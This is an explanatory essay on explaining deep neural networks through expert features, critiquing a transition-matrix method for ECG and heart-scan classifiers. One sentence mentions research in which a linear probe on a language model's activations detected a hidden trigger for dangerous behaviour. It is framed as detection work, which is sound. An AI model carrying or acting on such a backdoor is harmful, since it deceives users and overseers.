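# Explaining deep neural networks through expert-chosen features instead of surrogate models

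## Explaining a trained network in an expert's terms: the background

A deep neural network uses thousands or millions of numerical weights to turn an input, such as an image or a heart recording, into a prediction. Training adjusts these weights to fit examples. The weights have no agreed meaning, so even a correct prediction comes without reasons that a specialist could check. One remedy is to relate the network's internal activity or output to expert features, which are quantities or properties that specialists named in advance and can measure or label, such as the width of a spike in a heartbeat or the symmetry of a mole.

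An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of curves. A normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, continues with a tall narrow spike, the QRS complex, and ends with a broader T wave. *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features* (2024) describes a network that sorts heartbeats into nine classes and labels 99.13% of the test beats correctly. One of the classes is the premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. Cardiologists diagnose it from a missing P wave, a misshapen QRS complex that lasts 120 milliseconds or more, and a full compensatory pause, which means that the intervals before and after the extra beat add up to two normal ones. A cardiologist who asks why the network gave a beat this label could check an answer in these terms against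 the trace, but nothing in the network is labeled with them.

What the network does contain is a chain of layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write it as

f(x) = f_L( … f₂(f₁(x)) … )

where x is the input and L the number of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, forms a weighted sum of them and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations, and together they form a vector, a(x). In the heartbeat network the last layer before the output has 8,192 of them. Training rewards correct labels at the end of the chain and puts no pressure on any single activation to match something in a cardiology textbook. The problem has not gone away with larger models. Duan (2026), in *CADENCE*, still calls the physiological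 knowledge inside large pretrained ECG networks opaque, and finds that single activations line up with clinical and waveform properties much less well than patterns learned from many activations together.

An explanation can come from the design of the model or from later analysis. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, call networks intrinsic if they are designed to produce an explanation along with each output. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. An auditor rarely has a choice between the two because, as Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, someone inspecting a finished system cannot insist that its makers should have used an interpretable design.

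Explanations also differ in scope. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines local interpretability as being able to understand the reasons for a specific decision, and global interpretability as being able to follow the model's whole logic to every possible outcome. A cardiologist looking at one odd beat wants a local explanation, while a regulator wants to know how the model behaves across all patients with a given disease, which a few well-chosen cases cannot show. Wagner and colleagues take an intermediate approach, averaging local explanations over many patients with the same diagnosis, and call the result "glocal".

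Post-hoc explanations of deep networks come in three broad families, namely saliency maps, surrogate models and explanations through expert features.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affect the output according to some rule. The basic rule uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrive at it from a linear classifier, which scores an image I as S(I) = w·I + b. There the size of each weight in w directly gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, but close to one particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

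S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I evaluated at I₀

The map shows the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network and requires no annotation beyond the class labels used in training. For an ECG, the same derivative gives one number per voltage sample.

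A large gradient value at a point in the input means that a small change there would change the score a lot. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the gradient explains a variation in the output but not the output's value. For a car detector, it shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. The gradient also becomes noisier in deeper networks. Samek and colleagues fed a well-known image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient changed far faster from frame to frame than the "barbell" score did. Averaging the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of the input reduces this noise somewhat. Separate experiments have examined whether the resulting maps are reliable.

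Even a reliable map would not fully answer the cardiologist's question. Wagner and colleagues trained networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, and examined diagnoses including complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault whose dominant sign is a QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds. The maps for this diagnosis put most of the weight on the R peak, the top of the spike, in one chest lead, which is roughly the right place. But a map does not show whether a high voltage, a low voltage or a particular shape at that place mattered, and Wagner and colleagues found it difficult to judge from the map what role the QRS width played. This difficulty seems inherent to such maps, because a width is a distance between two points on the curve and cannot be marked at any single one.

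### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to reproduce a network's outputs, so that people can read it instead of the network. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers generally accept as readable. A surrogate may approximate the whole network or only its behaviour on inputs close to a particular one.

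The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It treats the network f as a sealed box that returns an output for any input. The analyst first describes the input x as a list of components that a person can recognise, each either present (1) or absent (0). For a text these are words; for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and an absent patch appears in grey. For a heartbeat they could be stretches of the trace. The recipe then has three steps:

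1. Perturb. Switch off random subsets of the components, and run the network on each altered input z.
2. Weight. Give each altered input a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so that inputs close to the original count most.
3. Fit. Find a simple model g whose predictions match the network's outputs on these weighted examples.

Formally, the explanation is the solution of

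ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

in which G is the class of simple models under consideration, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear models Ribeiro and colleagues take the weighted squared error,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the altered inputs and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes z. The penalty is infinite for any model with more than K nonzero weights, so the reader never gets more than K components to look at. Solving this exactly is intractable. In practice LIME first picks K components with the lasso, a form of regression that forces most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

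The output is short and easy to read. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The method can also expose a bad classifier. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it classified at least one post based on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts are in the atheism class.

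The loss compares g with the network's output and doesn't use the true label. It therefore measures fidelity, which is how closely an explanation's predictions match the network's, rather than accuracy, which is how often predictions are right. The two can differ. Suppose a network and a decision tree each mislabel 10 beats in 100, with no beat mislabeled by both. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 20 beats, so the tree's fidelity is 80% overall and zero on the network's errors, which are probably the cases someone most wants explained.

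### Expert features and the missing partner

The third family starts from features that specialists already use. For each input x, the analyst obtains the value c(x) of an expert feature, such as the QRS width in milliseconds, and records the activations a(x) of one layer. The analyst then looks for a relation between the two, without changing the network. A common tool is a linear probe, a small model of the form ĉ = W·a + b that estimates the feature from the activations. The heartbeat study uses a transition matrix, which does this for a whole list of features at once by least squares. If specialists can recognise a property but have no measurement for it, the analyst uses a set of labelled examples instead, and the property is called a concept.

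The drawback is that someone has to choose the vocabulary first. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probes for language models, notes that this limits the analyst to properties with annotated data and to those that seemed relevant beforehand, which may bias the conclusions. If a network depends on something cardiologists have never named, this method will not find it.

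The research group behind the heartbeat study had earlier taken a more direct approach, pairing the network with an interpretable model. A second, conventional model learns the same task from the same data, using features a person can understand, and the analyst then translates the network's internal features into the second model's features. The paired model is not necessarily a surrogate, because it may have learned from the diagnoses themselves rather than from the network's outputs. In that case, nothing in its training pushed it towards the network's particular mistakes.

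The most common reason pairing fails is that no partner exists. *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare* starts from the observation that, in practice, people often have a deep network but no equivalent conventional model. Building one takes work. For example, *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models for Multi-Label Structural Heart Disease Screening* (2026) benchmarks its networks against a feature-based model. Software extracts 166 descriptors of beat timing, waveform shape, frequency content and relations between leads from each ten-second recording. A separate gradient-boosted classifier for each of six diagnostic targets then adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The descriptors have names, but a person probably could not follow the sum of all those trees, and boosted ensembles are not on Guidotti and colleagues' list of readable models.

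A partner model that works from the raw input avoids the work of extracting features, but individual raw inputs mean nothing on their own. Samek and colleagues point out that explanations based on input features assume that the recipient understands those features. In their example of a network that predicts the strength of concrete, anyone understands "cement" and "water", but "superplasticizer" may need an expert. Even an expert can't interpret a single pixel. The ECG networks of Wagner and colleagues take in 2.5 seconds of signal from 12 leads at 100 samples a second, or 3,000 voltages. Because the signal is cropped at random, the same sample position can fall on a P wave in one recording and on a flat stretch in another. A decision tree over these voltages would therefore be useless to a cardiologist, even though it would be formally transparent.

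The last obstacle is that a surrogate may not be faithful to the network. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a network is highly nonlinear even very close to an input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and that it remains a challenge to explain complex models in a way that is both globally faithful and readable. The surrogate's components may also be unsuitable. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. The analyst can measure and report how well the surrogate g predicts the network f on the perturbed inputs. Using expert features as inputs makes a surrogate easier to read, but its predictions may still be based on different factors from the network's.

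Reading expert features from the activations avoids these problems because no second model has to make the diagnosis. But a feature may be present in the activations without affecting the decision.

### Encoded and used

A feature is encoded if its value can be read from the network's activations. It is used if changing it, with all else held fixed, would change the network's output. A network can encode a feature without using it. Suppose a network has two activations, (a₁, a₂), its output is f = a₁, and the expert feature is c = a₂. A linear probe with weights (0, 1) recovers c exactly on every input. Changing the activations from (2, 5) to (2, 9) moves the probe's reading from 5 to 9 but leaves the output at 2. The derivative of f with respect to a₂ is zero everywhere, so the network does not use c. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy could wrongly conclude that it does.

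Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a slightly richer example, a network that adds three numbers i, j and k. Its middle layer has three units holding i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output copies only the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe finds i + j in the first unit and k in the third, which suggests that the network first adds i and j and then adds k to the result. We can test this by replacing the first unit's value with 9, the value it would have for the input (4, 5, 6). If the network worked this way, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12, but it remains 6.

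Changing i in the input changes the answer, so the sum i + j does affect the output, through the second unit. Intervening on the first unit therefore shows that the network does not use that copy of the sum, but not that it ignores the sum altogether. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing the internal workings of networks, makes the same point about experiments that erase a property from the activations. If erasing the property degrades the output, the property probably mattered, provided the erasure did not damage something else. If the output is unaffected, the network may have used a redundant copy.

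The evidence that Belinkov reviews is mixed on whether trained networks use the information they encode. In one experiment on a language model, researchers used a probe's gradients to adjust the activations towards the correct grammatical number. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, which showed that the probe had found something the model used. In another experiment, researchers repeatedly projected out of the activations everything a linear probe could find about properties such as parts of speech. High probe accuracy for a property did not reliably mean that removing it caused a large loss of performance. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested more directly whether networks encode information they do not need. They trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a property, so that the property could not help with the task, and probes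 could still learn to predict it from the activations.

A probe can also succeed because of its own capacity to fit labels. With thousands of activations and few examples, a linear model can match almost any set of labels, even random ones. The standard check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. This check helps test whether the network encodes a feature, but not whether it uses the feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which experiments on the network must then confirm.

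For some purposes, such as raising an alarm at the right moment, it is enough that the network encodes a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites work on a language model with a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour, where a simple linear detector on the activations separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. But the cardiologist asked for the reason behind a label, and a feature can be part of that reason only if the network uses it.

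### When features go together

In the toy network, a₁ and a₂ could vary independently, but expert features seldom do. A beat that starts in the lower chambers tends to lack a P wave, and its QRS complex tends to be wide because the impulse spreads by an abnormal path. The beat's origin is a confounder, a variable that affects both a feature and the network's output and so can make the network appear to use a feature it ignores. If a network's output depended only on whether the P wave was missing, it would still rise and fall with QRS width across a hospital's recordings, and an analyst who compared the two could easily conclude that the network measures width.

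If a₁ and a₂ have mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ, and the output is still f = a₁ and the feature still c = a₂, then the best linear prediction of f from c is ρ·c. This prediction accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the output, or 81% when ρ = 0.9. A surrogate built on c alone would look like a fairly good imitation of the network, even though changing c with a₁ held fixed does not change the output.

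Correlation can also lead an analyst to the wrong direction for the feature inside the network. A probe fitted by least squares still finds the weights (0, 1), because c is exactly a₂. But a common shortcut is to subtract the average activations of low-c examples from those of high-c examples. If the two activations are linearly related, the resulting direction is proportional to (ρ, 1), since examples with a high a₂ also have a high a₁. Moving the activations along this direction raises the output by 0.9 for every unit of c, so the feature appears to be used, but the increase comes from moving a₁.

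The claim that the layer encodes the concept is also unsafe. Suppose the layer contains a₁ but not a₂. A probe can still use a₁ to produce an estimate of c that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true value. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this on synthetic text, with a network whose activations lacked the probed concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance level, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task. As the experimenters strengthened the correlation between concept and task in the data, the probe's accuracy rose, though the activations still did not contain the concept.

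When ρ = 1, no number of recordings can distinguish a network that depends on a₁ from one that depends on a₂. The analyst has to find or create cases that break the correlation, such as a beat with a wide QRS complex preceded by a normal P wave. Some occur naturally, as in bundle branch block, where the QRS complex is wide but the beat still begins in the usual place. If there are no natural cases, the analyst must edit the input or the activations. The network's response to the edited version may not reflect its behaviour on real patients, because it was never trained on anything similar.

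## Heart recordings: translating network activity into cardiologists' measurements

The heartbeat network produces 8,192 activations for each beat, but a cardiologist who suspects a premature ventricular contraction checks the P wave, the QRS complex and the pause after the beat. In *Toward explainable deep learning in healthcare through transition matrix and user-friendly features*, Barmak, Krak and colleagues convert the activations into these three features with a single matrix of weights, the transition matrix, which they fit by ordinary least squares. The harder tasks are obtaining good features and working out what a good fit proves.

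### Two feature tables for the same samples

Eight months earlier, four members of the group had published the method of pairing a network with an interpretable model in *Explainable Deep Learning: A Visual Analytics Approach with Transition Matrices* (Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, 2024). The method starts from two tables with one row per training sample. Table A contains the activations of the network's last layer before the output, and Table B describes the same samples using the interpretable model's features. The transition matrix T converts a row of A into an estimate of the matching row of B. The analyst can then run the network on a new input and multiply the resulting activations by T to estimate the interpretable model's features for that input.

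The first test used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A small network supplied 490 activations per image, and table B held the 784 pixel values, so T had to redraw each digit from the activations. On 1,000 test images, the redrawn digits had an average structural similarity of 0.697 to the originals, where 1 means identical. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 17.94 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 grey levels out of 255. The digits were recognisable, with rough edges and uneven strokes, so the activations encode a good deal of the image. But the redrawn digits do little to explain why the network classifies a digit as a 4, because the pixels are the input whose effect needed explaining.

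The second test used 10,000 pairs of headlines and articles from the Fake News Challenge, a competition to classify whether an article agrees with, disagrees with, discusses or is unrelated to a headline. The network, a version of the language model RoBERTa, produced 768 activations per pair. Table B held 1,024 word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. After translation, Radiuk and colleagues report an average F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) of 77.76% across the four stances, compared with 77.71% for the published RoBERTa system on which they modelled theirs.

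This close match is weak evidence that the individual word weights are correct. T turns 768 numbers into 1,024, and a linear map into a larger space can preserve all the information in the original numbers. A classifier could then do about as well on the translated numbers as on the activations, even if the weights were wrong. Three heartbeat features cannot preserve all the information in 8,192 activations, so a good score there would be stronger evidence.

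In the published peer reviews, one reviewer called the validation weak and asked for comparisons with existing methods. Another asked what the matrix T offered over class activation mapping, a kind of saliency map, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. Radiuk and colleagues answer in the final paper that T gives one explanation for the whole model, while those methods tend to explain single cases. They also acknowledge that the explanation may lose fidelity if the interpretable model is much simpler than the network.

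### Deriving the transition matrix

The aim is to find a matrix T, with k rows and l columns, such that

AT ≈ B

Usually no T achieves this exactly, so the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, ‖AT − B‖². Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

AᵀA T = AᵀB

If no activation is a linear combination of the others, AᵀA has an inverse, and the solution is

T = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB = A⁺B

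A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, which replaces the ordinary inverse when A is not square. For a new sample with activation row vector a, the estimated features are aT.

Both papers also print the relation as B = TA, but the matrices' dimensions do not allow multiplication in that order. In the heartbeat study, T has 8,192 rows and 3 columns, while A has 52,180 rows and 8,192 columns. Later in Barmak and colleagues' paper, the formulas for T and for new samples use the correct order.

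A small example shows the calculation. Take three beats with two activations each, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and QRS widths of 120, 80 and 190 milliseconds. Multiplying out gives

AᵀA = [2 1; 1 2] and AᵀB = [310; 270]

where semicolons separate rows. The inverse of AᵀA is ⅓ · [2 −1; −1 2], and therefore

T = [(620 − 270)/3; (−310 + 540)/3] ≈ [116.7; 76.7]

Each unit of the first activation adds 116.7 milliseconds to the estimated width, and each unit of the second adds 76.7. The estimates for the three beats are 116.7, 76.7 and 193.3, each off by 3.3 milliseconds. An exact fit is impossible because the third beat's activations are the sum of the first two beats', so its width would have to be 200 rather than 190. For a new beat with activations (1, 0.5), the estimate is 116.7 + 38.3 = 155 milliseconds, well above the 120 that cardiologists use as the limit.

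Neurons in a real layer often duplicate one another. If a third activation is an exact copy of the first, AᵀA has no inverse, and infinitely many matrices fit equally well, since the two copies can share the 116.7 in any proportion. Singular value decomposition resolves this. It writes A as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ contains only zeros apart from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. The pseudo-inverse is then

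A⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ

where Σ⁺ is the transpose of Σ with every nonzero σ replaced by 1/σ. (Barmak and colleagues print the decomposition of A with U and V exchanged, but their formula for A⁺ is this one.) Among all the best-fitting matrices, this formula picks the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. In the example it gives 58.3 to the first activation and 58.3 to its copy. A small entry in T therefore does not mean that a neuron carries little information about the feature, because the neuron may simply share the work with others.

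Small singular values can make the estimates unstable. In a numerical example by Radiuk and colleagues, the singular values range from about 8.7 down to 0.1. The pseudo-inverse multiplies variation along the strongest direction by 0.12 and along the weakest by 10, so a little noise in the weakest direction can noticeably change the estimated features.

Each column of T depends only on the matching column of B, so a badly measured feature does not affect the estimates of the others. Each column of T is also nearly the same as a regression concept vector, which researchers have fitted for measurements of breast cancer tissue. Unlike the usual linear probe, the formulas contain no constant term, so a beat whose activations were all zero would get an estimated QRS width of zero. Adding a column of ones to A would fix this.

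### Building the experts' table

Barmak and colleagues do without the second model and have specialists design table B, in five steps:

1. A panel of cardiologists and imaging specialists lists the features that doctors use to recognise each class. The features should be clinically relevant, measurable, distinct from one another and acceptable to the whole panel.
2. For each feature, the panel sets the numerical intervals that belong to each class.
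3. The panel decides how to measure each feature, for example with an established algorithm, a formula or a model trained for the purpose.
4. Several experts measure the same samples independently, and the panel tries out the features on part of the data and revises the list.
5. The team measures every training sample and enters the values in B.

Before calculating T, the analyst projects the rows of both tables onto a plane and checks that the classes form similar groups in the two pictures.

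It is doubtful how much of the fourth step took place. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, had appeared at a workshop two months before. It describes a single expert and has no validation step. The two versions have identical results, and the later one contains no figures on how closely the experts' measurements agreed.

The procedure also weakens the premise that no interpretable model is available, because anyone with the diagnoses can train a simple classifier on the resulting table. *Constructing Interpretable Prediction Models with 1D DNNs* (2024) describes a related experiment, in which a network extracted features from ECGs and a logistic regression used them to detect conditions such as atrial fibrillation and myocardial infarction. The regression was about as accurate as a more complex convolutional network. A partner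 model for ECGs is therefore feasible, although it would still need something like T to connect it to the activations of the network in use.

### The heartbeat test

The recordings come from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of 48 ECGs, each about half an hour long. The network receives three beats at a time, the one it must classify and its two neighbours. The neighbours matter for the explanation because a compensatory pause cannot be detected from a single beat, as Kovalchuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI in Medicine*. Table A has one row for each of the 52,180 training beats. All three columns of table B concern the premature ventricular contraction, one of the nine classes.

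Filling in 52,180 rows by hand would have taken the cardiologists too long, so Barmak and colleagues automated the measurements. NeuroKit2, an open-source toolkit, looked for the P wave. It also supplied the intervals between R peaks for the pause. The rule for a full compensatory pause allows some error:

|2·RRₙ − (RRprev + RRnext)| < tolerance

where RRₙ is the average interval between normal beats, and the other two are the intervals before and after the extra beat. If normal beats are 800 milliseconds apart and an extra beat comes after 500, the next normal beat should follow 1,100 milliseconds later, since 500 + 1,100 = 2 × 800. If it follows after only 900, the sum is 200 short. The paper does not give the tolerance, so it is unclear how large a shortfall would still count as a full pause.

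The widened and misshapen QRS complex was too difficult for these tools, so the team trained a small neural network to recognise it. This brings back part of the original problem, because T now translates the activations of one network into the output of another, and a cardiologist who doubts that a QRS complex is misshapen has no formula to check. Any systematic mistake the second network makes is also recorded in B as a fact about the beat.

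As described, all three features are yes-or-no answers, so the cardiologist learns that a QRS complex is wide and misshapen, but not that it lasts 150 milliseconds. Least squares also gives numbers such as 0.8 or 0.3 rather than a yes or no, so someone has to decide which values count as a yes and which combinations of answers indicate a premature ventricular contraction. Barmak and colleagues do not state the rule they used, though their main result depends on it.

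That result is a value of Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose the network labels 100 of 1,000 beats as premature ventricular contractions, the estimated features also lead to 100 such labels, and 90 beats are in both groups. The two then agree on 980 beats, so Pₒ = 0.98. Chance agreement is Pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.98 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.89. A method that never diagnosed a premature contraction would agree with the network on 90% of the beats, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa is therefore a better measure of fidelity than plain agreement when the class of interest is rare.

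Barmak and colleagues calculate two kappas on the test beats. The first, 0.98, measures the network's accuracy by comparing its classes with the database's annotations. The second, 0.89, measures the explanation's fidelity by comparing the network's classes with those derived from the estimated features.

The abstract mixes these up. It presents 0.89, and the corresponding 0.80 from the second experiment, as the models' agreement with expert annotations, and the conclusion repeats this. By the definitions in the body of the paper, both numbers compare the network with a translation of its own activations. Experts' diagnoses affect them only indirectly, through the network's training and the choice of features. A reader who sees only the abstract would underestimate the networks' accuracy and think that experts had confirmed the explanations.

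### The heart scan test

The second experiment used magnetic resonance images of the heart from the Automatic Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge, with 100 patients for training and 50 for testing. The network sorts patients into five classes, one of them normal, and supplies 1,024 activations per patient. The explanation again covers only one class, dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, is enlarged and pumps weakly.

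Table B has 20 columns. They include the volumes of both ventricles when full and after contraction, the ratios between these volumes, the mass of the heart muscle, and several statistics on the thickness of its wall. With only 100 patients, the cardiologists could determine the values themselves. One of the most important features is the left ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of blood that it pumps out with each beat:

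ejection fraction = (full volume − volume after contraction) / full volume

A ventricle that holds 200 millilitres when full and 140 after contraction has an ejection fraction of 30%, well below the 45% limit that Barmak and colleagues use.

These are numerical measurements, unlike the yes-or-no answers for the heartbeats, but a linear method can't estimate them all equally well. If the activations encode the two volumes linearly, then the ejection fraction, which depends on their ratio, is not a linear function of the activations, and T can only approximate it. The estimated ejection fraction may then contradict the one a doctor would calculate from the two estimated volumes. Comparing them would be an easy check on the explanation, but the published results do not include it.

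| | Heartbeats | Heart scans |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 52,180 beats | 100 patients |
| Activations per sample | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Expert features | 3 | 20 |
| Kappa, network and annotations | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) |
| Kappa, network and estimated features | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |

The ranges in the table are the reported 95% confidence intervals, and those for the heart scans are too narrow for 50 patients. A rough standard error for kappa is

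SE ≈ √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/n) / (1 − Pₑ)

If the five classes are equally common, 10 of the 50 test patients have dilated cardiomyopathy. Then Pₑ is about 0.68, and a kappa of 0.80 means that Pₒ is about 0.94. The standard error is about 0.11, which gives an interval from about 0.6 to 1. Narrowing the interval to 0.76 to 0.84 would take around 1,400 patients. A kappa of 0.80 means about three disagreements and 0.87 means about two, so the network's accuracy and the explanation's fidelity differ by about one patient.

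The interval for the second kappa, from the heartbeat data, is exactly as wide as the first, although its test set must have been far larger. If the test set contained a fifth of the beats, or about 13,000, the margin should be between 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0.04. A single method of calculation is unlikely to have produced both intervals. A smaller problem is that the reported accuracy of over 96.5% on the heart scans seems inconsistent with the kappa of 0.87. With 50 patients, that accuracy allows at most one error, whereas the kappa implies about two if 10 patients have the disease. The evaluation may have counted images rather than patients. That would make the sample larger, but images of the same heart are not independent, and the intervals would still be too narrow.

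### When any table fits

The heart scan experiment has a more basic weakness, because it has far more activations than patients. For each feature, the 100 training patients provide 100 equations, and T has 1,024 weights with which to satisfy them. Provided that the patients' activation vectors are linearly independent, which is almost certain with so many activations, AAᵀ has an inverse and the pseudo-inverse becomes A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Then

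AT = AAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹B = B

The fit is perfect whatever values B contains, even if the patients' ejection fractions are shuffled or replaced with unrelated numbers. An exact match on the training patients is therefore no evidence that the network encodes the measurements in B.

The three-beat example shows the same thing on a small scale. Fitted to the first two beats alone, T is (120, 80) and reproduces both widths exactly. For the third beat it gives 200 milliseconds, an error of 10, compared with 3.3 when T is fitted to all three beats. In their numerical example, Radiuk and colleagues fit a matrix for five activations and four features to three of fifteen samples. The error is zero on those three but reaches 0.92 on the other twelve, more than a quarter of the length of that sample's feature vector. When they use nine samples, none has zero error, and the largest error falls to 0.21.

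For a new patient, the estimate aT equals (aA⁺)B, where aA⁺ is a list of 100 numbers, one for each training patient. The new patient's estimated ejection fraction is therefore a weighted sum of the training patients' ejection fractions, and some weights may be negative. This can work well if the new patient resembles the training patients in ways that matter for the feature. Only measurements on patients outside the training set can show whether it works well.

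The kappa of 0.80 comes from test patients, so it is evidence, though thin. Two standard precautions would have strengthened it. One is the selectivity check described earlier, with shuffled features in place of random labels. The other is ridge regression, which replaces AᵀA with AᵀA + λI, where λ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. This penalises large weights and limits the influence of weak directions. Barmak and colleagues mention regularization, cross-validation and external datasets as possible improvements, but report no results with them.

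The heartbeat experiment has about six beats for each activation, so T cannot fit them all exactly. But the beats come from at most 48 recordings, and successive beats from one person look similar. In the later study, Kovalchuk and colleagues randomly split the data into training and test sets several times. If the earlier split was also random by beat, the same people appear in both sets, and the kappa of 0.89 may not hold for a new patient.

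### Features or just the diagnosis

The second kappa can be high even if the network does not encode the expert features. Suppose the last layer contained only the diagnosis, with activations (1, 0) for every beat the network classifies as a premature ventricular contraction and (0, 1) for every other beat. Least squares then fills T with group averages. If the P wave is missing in 95% of the first group and 5% of the second, the column for this feature is (0.95, 0.05), so every beat with the diagnosis gets an estimate of 0.95 and every other beat gets 0.05. With the threshold at one half, the estimate always reproduces the network's own label, and kappa is 1. Yet this layer has no information on the P wave of any particular beat, so a beat from the second group that lacks one still gets 0.05.

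Real layers contain more than the diagnosis, but the published numbers do not show how close the heartbeat network comes to encoding the diagnosis alone. The danger is greatest in the layer that Barmak and colleagues chose, the last one before the output, because training pushes that layer to separate the classes. It is also greater when all the features are part of the definition of a single disease.

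Comparing each estimated feature with the measured one, separately within each class, would test this. If T gave a high value for the QRS feature on beats with bundle branch block, which the heartbeat data include, and a low value on normal ones, that would show that the network encodes something about the QRS complex itself. The measurements would take little work, since the software that filled in table B could also process the test beats. But Barmak and colleagues do not report the error for any individual feature in either experiment. The kappas measure agreement only on the final classes, where errors in the estimated P wave and pause can cancel out.

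### Whether the decision depends on the features

Even perfect estimates of every feature would show only that the network encodes the features. The formula T = A⁺B contains the activations and the experts' measurements, but not the weights that connect the last layer to the output. In the three-beat example, one network could compute its output from the first activation alone and another from the second alone. Both would have the same table A, and so the same transition matrix and the same estimated QRS widths. The second activation would add 76.7 milliseconds per unit to the estimated QRS width even in the first network, whose output doesn't depend on it.

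The second kappa does involve the network's output, but only by comparing labels across the test set. The beat's origin, the confounder described earlier, can produce such agreement. In this respect the procedure resembles a surrogate model that receives expert features. Neither experiment tested whether editing the inputs or activations changed the output. Barmak and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the kappa of 0.89 that the expert's features can "reliably replicate" the network's decisions. That may be true of the labels, but the kappa does not establish the reasons behind them.

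Most of the limits they state are practical. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and labelling, so the method may need adjusting for each one. Doctors would need training and quick results, and patient data would need protection. Experts may disagree on which features matter or measure them inconsistently, and a fixed list may miss patterns nobody thought of. Many of the features are also strongly correlated, which makes an explanation harder to read. For nonlinear networks, they suggest adding SHAP or LIME, which would at least examine how the output responds to changes in the input. The journal version of the study says the method can be applied to other clinical problems with minimal adjustments, but the workshop version says new data sources may require significant reconfiguration.

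### The 2025 follow-up

Soon afterwards, Kovalchuk and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, again classified beats from the MIT-BIH database into nine classes and explained the results with cardiologists' features. Their software looks for each feature in the ECG itself instead of using a transition matrix. It selects the stretch of the trace where the feature should appear, then tries a formula or statistical measure. If that fails, it compares the stretch with training examples, and as a last resort it uses a separate neural network. The doctor sees the trace with the relevant part highlighted, such as the place where a P wave should be.

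This study covers more types of heartbeat than the earlier one, with feature lists for normal beats and four kinds of abnormal ones. Such lists depend on the available recordings. For example, doctors recognise right bundle branch block by at least five features, but the software could illustrate only two of them because the database lacks some of the necessary leads.

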